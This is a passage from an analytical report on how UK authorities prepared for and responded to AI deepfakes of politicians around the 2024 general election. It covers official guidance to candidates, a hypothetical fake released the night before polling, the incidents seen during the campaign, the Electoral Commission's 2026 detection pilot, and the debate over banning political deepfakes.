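The effect of a referral therefore depended on the company's rules, and X's rules had reportedly allowed it to keep the Starmer recording up. Meta, Google, X and Microsoft later signed an accord pledging to tackle deceptive AI in elections, as Mishcon de Reya noted, but no British regulator could enforce it.

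### The advice to candidates

The government gave its most practical advice on deepfakes to the people most likely to appear in them. A briefing for candidates from June 2024, the UK government's *I am a candidate, how can I improve my security?* (2024), covers physical safety, hacking and online abuse before it reaches "AI generated disinformation". An apparently slightly earlier version, DLUHC's *Guidance to candidates*, from the local government department, has the same four instructions for anyone affected:

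1. Report the material to the platform.
2. Report it to your party, which should be able to take the case further with platforms or the police.
3. Think before responding, because a response may spread the material. If an official response is necessary, use official channels and "avoid referencing the disinformation".
4. Call 999 if a threat or danger is immediate.

The briefing linked to the UK government's longer *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials*. The version now public was updated in March 2025, so parts of it may differ from what candidates saw in 2024. The guidance begins with prevention. It advises candidates to keep official and personal devices separate, use strong passwords with two-step verification, learn each platform's reporting rules in advance, and think about how much they share online, since personal details can make a fake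 more convincing.

Most of this protects well against hackers but much less against voice cloning, because candidates have to speak in public to campaign, and anyone can copy the audio of their speeches.

The 2025 version repeats the four instructions almost word for word but adds that independent candidates should go straight to the platforms or police, because they have no central party to help them. The 2024 briefing did not include this advice, although independents were the least likely to have a press officer or a contact at Meta.

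Under the longer guidance, election staff should report deepfakes, and any false information about when, where or how to vote, to the Returning Officer, who is responsible for running the election in a constituency. The Returning Officer should then contact the Electoral Commission and the local police officer who specialises in elections. Candidates "may wish" to tell the Returning Officer too, and anyone who suspects a crime should go to the police as soon as possible. The guidance does not call for the Returning Officer to tell voters that a recording of a candidate is fake.

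The advice to avoid mentioning the false material is in tension with Tugendhat's public warnings about the Starmer and Khan recordings. Those clips were already spreading quickly, whereas a fake of a little-known candidate might not be. But the briefing set no threshold for how widely a fake must spread before it needs an answer, and its wording is hard to apply to the worst cases. A candidate can counter a false report that they have withdrawn by posting that they are still standing, but it is difficult to deny a fake recording of them insulting their constituents without saying what it is.

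### Preparations, published and unpublished

Jarvis later gave the Joint Committee a list of what officials had done before the election. The main dates were:

- **January 2024:** security agencies held webinars for candidates.
- **11 March:** the elections minister hosted a security webinar for Returning Officers, with a follow-up on 25 March.
- **13 March:** updated security advice for all potential candidates went online.
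- **25 April:** the Home Office led a cross-party meeting of the taskforce on preparations for the election.
- **10 June:** departments, police and security agencies published a further update, with guidance on protective, cyber and information security.
- **14 June:** police held three national security briefings that all candidates could attend.

Most of the list dealt with assault, intimidation and hacking, but Jarvis compiled it in answer to a question about physical and cyber security, so it may leave out work on disinformation. He mentioned plans for protecting candidates at the April meeting but did not say whether the parties discussed what to do about a deepfake. There were about 4,500 candidates, and 1,084 people attended police briefings, including some who went on a candidate's behalf. Those briefings covered protests and public order. No one has published a count of how many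 candidates read the pages on AI.

Sunak called the election on 22 May, and Jarvis told the committee that planners had assumed it would come later. The June update appeared three days after the list of candidates was final and less than four weeks before polling day.

On 25 March, the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, told MPs there would "always be limits" to the ability of agencies or companies to call out fakes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber-security and UK Democracy* (2024). He wanted the public to treat such images with much more scepticism and said he would raise this with the Education Secretary. The election was just over three months away, so lessons in schools were not going to reach many voters in time.

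The government also had plans that it did not publish. Jarvis told the Joint Committee that his predecessors had developed "a cross-government response to foreign information operations" like those in other countries' elections. He did not explain what would trigger it, who would lead it or whether anyone would make a public statement. He described it as a response to foreign operations, so it is unclear whether officials could have used it for a fake whose origin they did not know. The Cabinet Office said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that it had drawn on "a significant range of analysis" of the risks of AI to elections, but the only publication it cited was a general paper for the AI Safety Summit.

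The Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, staffed by civil servants from the Cabinet Office and the local government department, was responsible for joining these plans together. It works with the devolved administrations, local councils and the Electoral Commission, according to a Cabinet Office minister's answer, *Elections* (Oppong-Asare, 2025). Before elections it sets up an "election cell" to coordinate how security risks are handled. For the May 2026 elections the cell was due to include the Home Office, DSIT, the Foreign Office, the intelligence agencies, the police and the commission, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for Building Safety, Fire and Democracy, MHCLG* (2026). The 2024 arrangement was probably similar. The cell's procedures are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a rule for deciding that a recording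 was false or for telling voters.

### A fake on the night before polling

Suppose that at 9pm on 3 July 2024, ten hours before the polls open, an anonymous account on X posts a fake 30-second audio clip. In it, a voice like that of a candidate in a close seat tells a friend that she has been taking money from a property developer. Local Facebook groups then share the clip.

Under the published advice, the candidate first reports the clip to X and Facebook. The companies check it against their own rules, and nobody can fine them under the Online Safety Act for leaving it up. She then calls her party, which may have better contacts at both companies. DSIT officials can also refer the post to the companies if their monitoring team notices it or the party alerts them. X can still reply that it cannot tell whether the audio is fake.

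She also calls the police. This time there is a plausible offence, because the clip is a false statement about her personal conduct just before an election. But the police have to find out who posted it, and allegations under election law go to a specialist division of the Crown Prosecution Service, none of which will happen overnight. Voters also cannot tell from an investigation whether the recording is real. In the Khan case, the Metropolitan Police publicly described the clip as artificial within a day. A local force might do the same, but the guidance did not require it to.

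The Returning Officer can pass her report to the Electoral Commission, but the Commission does not regulate what people say about candidates. If the voice had instead said that the polling station had moved, the Commission would have had a clear role, because it had promised to "proactively correct" false information about voting.

The Institute for Government's *How are crises managed during a general election campaign?* explains that ministers stay in office during a campaign and can act in an emergency. But most government communication had stopped on 25 May, except where it was essential to keep government and public services running, under the Government Communication Service's *General Election guidance* (2024). The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) also required civil servants to avoid even appearing to take part in party politics. Tugendhat could speak up as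 he had for Starmer, but he was now a candidate himself, and if he vouched for a fellow Conservative the night before the vote, many people would take it as campaigning. Evidence of a foreign operation would make an official warning easier to justify, and the unpublished plan might have provided for such a warning, but officials would be very unlikely to have that evidence by morning.

That leaves the candidate, her party and journalists. Newspapers and fact-checkers can publish at any hour, but broadcasters must stop discussing election issues when the polls open at 7am, and an editor might hesitate to cover the clip. An outside study recommended that the taskforce rehearse for deepfakes of candidates with election officials and the media, and also raised the problem of polling-day broadcasting restrictions, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general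 election*.

No published law, guidance or plan made a public body responsible for telling voters that the clip was false. The candidate would have to tell them herself, and official advice was to avoid mentioning the recording. Voting would go ahead, because once Parliament has dissolved there is no clear procedure for postponing a general election unless the monarch dies. If the police identified whoever posted the clip, prosecutors would normally have until the following July to bring a case under election law, and the maximum penalty would be a fine.

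## How the preparations fared in the election and since

### Warnings in the last days of Parliament

On 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called the election, the Labour MP Margaret Beckett wrote to him as chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. The committee published her letter the next morning because it was unsure that the public understood the threats, according to its *JCNSS calls on Prime Minister to defend the UK’s democracy* (2024).

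Beckett warned that people with few technical skills could now make and spread convincing political fakes, and that the danger came from "both foreign and domestic" actors. She wanted the Electoral Commission to tell voters how to spot deepfakes "as a matter of priority", according to Computer Weekly's *Parliamentarians warn of UK election threat from Russia, China and North Korea*. She also asked Sunak to use the rest of the Parliament to bring the parties, election officials and security agencies together. The Parliament had two days left, according to The Record's *UK national security committee warns country ‘must be prepared’ for election interference* (2024).

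A government spokesperson told Computer Weekly that ministers were "well prepared" and said the taskforce had set up an election security unit, improved cyber protection for MPs and peers, and announced £31 million to protect democracy. The money was for politicians' physical security, so only the election unit was very relevant to deepfakes.

The election also cut short the committee's inquiry into defending democracy. The committee had planned to hear from two ministers in June, whom Rowe's *Election warning about deepfakes* named as Tugendhat, the taskforce's chair, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. It therefore never got to ask Tugendhat what he would do about a deepfake during the campaign.

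On 29 May the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommended that the taskforce and its election unit rehearse with local election officials, the media and social media companies for fakes of candidates and false information meant to stop people voting, according to *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024). The institute also asked the taskforce to keep a live repository of AI-generated material from elections so that officials could spot trends.

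These were good ideas, but they came very late, five weeks before polling day, when the people who needed to rehearse were already busy with a snap election. It is not publicly known whether the taskforce held any such exercise or started the repository. Jarvis's list of preparations includes neither, but it may be incomplete.

The institute's researchers had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were still to come. They saw little sign that it had kept any candidate from winning, and the institute was not predicting a stolen election.

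### The fakes of the campaign

Early in the campaign, someone altered footage of Wes Streeting, Labour's health spokesman, on the BBC programme *Politics Live* so that he seemed to insult his colleague Diane Abbott. A doctored video of Luke Akehurst, a Labour candidate, surfaced within a day or so. LabourList's *Streeting, Akehurst, who next?* added that John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, had also been a victim. Another fake, in which Streeting appears to swear at someone about the war in Gaza, got a million views, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Impact of Disinformation*.

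There is no public record of a minister or department responding to the Streeting and Akehurst fakes. The pre-election limits on government communication may explain the silence.

LabourList advised campaigns to have their own rapid-response team to challenge any deepfake as soon as possible. It acknowledged the usual worry that responding to an attack gives it more publicity, but thought deepfakes were different. For a clip with a million views, a quick challenge was surely better than following the official advice to avoid mentioning the false material.

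Russia was also involved in the campaign, though with cruder material. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told MPs in January 2025 that networks linked to the Russian government had used xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages to push pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. He cited an analysis by the Australian broadcaster ABC, published five days before the vote. The taskforce existed to counter such foreign interference, but these images were propaganda and did not need to pass as recordings of a real politician.

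People also made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, many of whom said the material distressed them. These fakes could do harm even if they fooled no one and changed no votes, and Stockwell warned that they might put women off standing for office.

Suspicion of AI also led to abuse of a real candidate. A Reform UK candidate's profile picture seemed to have been edited with AI, which prompted online rumours that the candidate did not exist. This was apparently the Clapham and Brixton Hill candidate who, according to UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, used an AI image for lack of a photographer.

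### Sixteen viral cases

Turing Institute researchers followed the election through public sources in June and July 2024. They identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Stockwell told MPs there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He said this was mainly because there was far less of this material than of ordinary false claims by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often already agreed with its message.

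The first reason is strong, but the second is weaker because a fake that changes nobody's mind may still persuade sympathisers to vote, as Afifi argued about the Slovak clip.

The figure of 16 is best read as a minimum. Researchers who rely on public sources will miss a fake in a WhatsApp group unless somebody reports it, and this count also left out anything that did not go viral. Such fakes can still matter in local races, which Stockwell himself thought were at greater risk because fewer fact-checkers and officials watch them. A general election consists of 650 local races, and Labour won one of them, Hendon, by 15 votes. Nobody has reported a deepfake there, but a few hundred views in the constituency could have been enough to change the result.

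Surveys suggest far more people came across deepfakes than a count of 16 might imply. Around a quarter of voters told the Electoral Commission they had seen or heard one during the campaign, and over half said they had seen misleading information about parties or candidates. In Ofcom's *UK General Election survey 2024 report*, 27% thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous week and 46% did not know whether they had.

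These results are compatible with the Turing count, since one popular clip can reach many people. Some respondents may also have been thinking of obvious jokes, such as a fake video of Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, playing Minecraft. But the surveys are a poor measure of deception, because someone who believed a fake was real would say they had not seen one, and someone who wrongly suspected a real video would say they had.

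Accounts of how viewers reacted also differ. The Australian Institute of International Affairs wrote that people had "no problem" identifying the fakes of Streeting and Farage, but The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) reported confusion about whether content was authentic. Ofcom's 46% figure fits the second account better.

### Why a quiet election proves little

Jarvis gave the government's assessment to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025. He said there were "no major information operations or cyber incidents" during the election, and that the incidents that did occur had no notable impact. The Foreign Office had watched known Russian networks, including one called Doppelganger, which promoted pro-Russian messages and tried to disrupt voting. Jarvis said attempted interference had stayed below "the relevant thresholds", but did not define them. His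 assessment was mainly about foreign states, so it is little help in judging fakes that British people made.

Jarvis gave the preparations only part of the credit. He pointed out that the election came earlier than most people had expected and that few thought it would be close. He said that with a later date and a tighter race, "it might have been a different story".

He was right to be cautious. A hostile state has little reason to spend money on an election whose winner seems obvious, and a surprise date leaves it less time to prepare. Either could have kept the campaign quiet even if the taskforce had done nothing. The Turing researchers also found no meaningful effect on the results of the French and European Parliament elections that summer. France and the EU had their own defences but not Britain's taskforce, so something other than the taskforce probably explains at least part of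 the outcome in Britain.

Better evidence would be a fake that officials caught early, or figures for how many posts DSIT referred to platforms and how quickly the platforms removed them. Jarvis wrote that the companies "largely engaged constructively and quickly with referrals", but he gave no numbers.

The preparations faced a harder test less than four weeks after the vote, when a teenager murdered three girls in Southport and false claims about the attack spread online. DSIT's monitoring team again asked platforms to remove posts, though deepfakes were not the main problem. Derek Twigg, an MP on the Joint Committee, complained that accurate information had been slow to reach the public. Baroness Jones replied that the government had responded "very quickly" but that the authorities were limited in what they could say, and Jarvis said ministers had not wanted to prejudice a trial. Their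 reasons were sound, but the episode showed that officials could be in close touch with the platforms and still struggle to tell the public what was true. They would face the same problem, with less time to respond, if a deepfake appeared on the eve of an election.

### Secrecy, the unanswered letter and public trust

Before the election, the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption criticised the taskforce's "lack of external engagement and visibility" in its *Submission to Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy inquiry* (2024). Tugendhat had promised no public report, and the Home Office later refused to release agendas or minutes.

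Jarvis has been somewhat more open. He told the committee in April 2025 that ministers on the taskforce had met three times since the election and that officials met regularly in between. He also explained what each department did. The government has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how officials detect a foreign network, but an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many deepfakes DSIT had referred to X or whether anyone had held a rehearsal.

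Beckett's letter went unanswered for months and may never have received a reply. In January 2025 Lord Browne, who had been on her committee, told the Lords that the letter was "still unanswered" and that it had recommended making political deepfakes illegal, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Hanson, for the Home Office, did not explain why no one had replied, but said that the government took deepfakes "extremely seriously" and that the taskforce would look at the issue. Before the letter, on 8 May 2024, the previous government's minister had told the Lords that existing offences "already address" the use of deepfakes to influence elections (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

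The committee's most important criticism was about public trust. Bill Esterson, a Labour MP, asked Jarvis in March 2025 whether the government was measuring the long-term effect of interference on public confidence. Jarvis called this "an ongoing process of work". Asked again how the government monitored the effect, he talked about cooperation with allies.

In a letter to Jarvis that July, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) welcomed the quiet election but warned that the next one might not be so secure. It recommended that the taskforce monitor how interference affects trust and participation as well as results. It cited Rory Cormac, an academic who had told the earlier committee that whether people see an election as legitimate matters more than whether interference changed the outcome.

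After the election, 83% of people told the Electoral Commission that it had been well run, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. This is reassuring, but people could be satisfied with how the election was run and still doubt the recordings of politicians they hear.

The committee also saw too little commitment to media literacy. Jarvis had pointed to almost £3 million in DSIT grants since 2022, about 4p per UK resident. The committee noted that the government's three-year programme had expired and that Ofcom had said of media literacy that "it is not Ofcom's role to do it all".

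### Alerts within three hours

The biggest practical change since 2024 was an Electoral Commission pilot to detect deepfakes online. The commission ran it with a Home Office innovation unit from April to June 2026, around the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. The system looked for audio and video that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates, and a human analyst checked whatever it flagged. The commission could then alert the candidate, refer the material to the police or ask a platform to remove it.

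The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave the main results at a panel that October, as reported by Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*:

- The system analysed about three million posts.
- It flagged 147 of them.
- Staff judged ten to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police.

Rangarajan said these posts had not had a "giant effect". The numbers suggest a small team could cope with the checking, but they do not measure how many deepfakes the system missed. Somebody would have to search a sample of the other posts by hand to find that out.

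Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reported a poll by the think tank Demos in which 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the same elections. This figure is not directly comparable with the commission's ten, because Demos asked about any AI-generated content, which would include a harmless cartoon, while the commission was counting serious deception.

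The commission now plans to warn candidates and parties within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing, because that is roughly how long one takes to go viral. Rangarajan called the approach "perpetrator neutral". It avoids the weakness in the taskforce's original mission, which covered only foreign interference.

Three hours is still a long time. In Slovakia, Monika Tódová learned of the fake recording of her about three and a quarter hours after it appeared on Telegram, so an alert at the three-hour mark would have reached her only 15 minutes sooner. The system would be more useful to a little-known candidate who has no press office and might not hear about a fake until the next day.

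An alert also leaves most of the work to the candidate because, Rangarajan said, it was not the commission's job to settle rival claims between candidates. The commission could not order a platform to remove anything during the pilot, though the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that it was seeking legally enforceable powers to do so. Rangarajan also doubted that the commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale and said that others could do it better.

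The need for such preparations has grown since 2024. The Alan Turing Institute found that people used AI in 2025 elections to try to reduce turnout and spread more sophisticated disinformation. In Ireland that October, a fake video released days before the vote showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She won anyway, but Rangarajan thought a similar fake in Britain would move "a significant amount of votes".

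### The refusal to ban political deepfakes

In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former minister, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The false communications offence, which took effect too late to cover the Khan clip, was in force by then but made no difference, probably because the harm from a false defection is political.

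Freeman and about five other MPs from different parties began discussing amendments to the government's elections bill, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs racing to tackle AI deepfakes ahead of next elections*. One of them, Labour's Emily Darlington, said MPs had "no protection" against people making deepfakes of them. That was slightly overstated for election periods but close to the truth at other times.

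The government refused peers' calls for a ban during a Lords debate on the bill at the end of November 2026, on the grounds, Mortimer reported, that there is no "reliable" way of telling what AI has made. Ministers had sounded more hopeful in March 2025, when Jones told the Joint Committee that researchers in a government deepfake detection challenge were "making huge strides".

The government's objection has some merit, because a ruling on a political recording depends on whether it is real. Detection tools gave contradictory results on the Starmer clip, and a mistaken ruling could suppress a genuine recording that voters ought to hear. The law on sexual deepfakes avoids this difficulty because sharing an intimate image without consent can be a crime whether the image is real or fake.

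But a court would not have to rely on software. It would have months to hear from the person depicted, examine the suspect's computer and look for the original footage. It could disprove Freeman's video by checking which party he belonged to. The difficulty of detecting deepfakes is therefore a better argument against forcing platforms to remove clips within hours than against punishing someone who knowingly makes one. A stronger objection to a ban is that it might cover satire, such as the Farage video, although careful drafting could exempt that.

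Two milder options rely on disclosure. Stockwell proposed that edited campaign adverts carry a record of who had changed them and how. Full Fact's *Political deepfakes* proposed requiring campaigners to clearly mark material that manipulates a political figure's voice or image. Either rule would make it easier to hold parties to account, but the person who posted the Starmer clip was not an official campaigner and would have been very unlikely to label it as fake.
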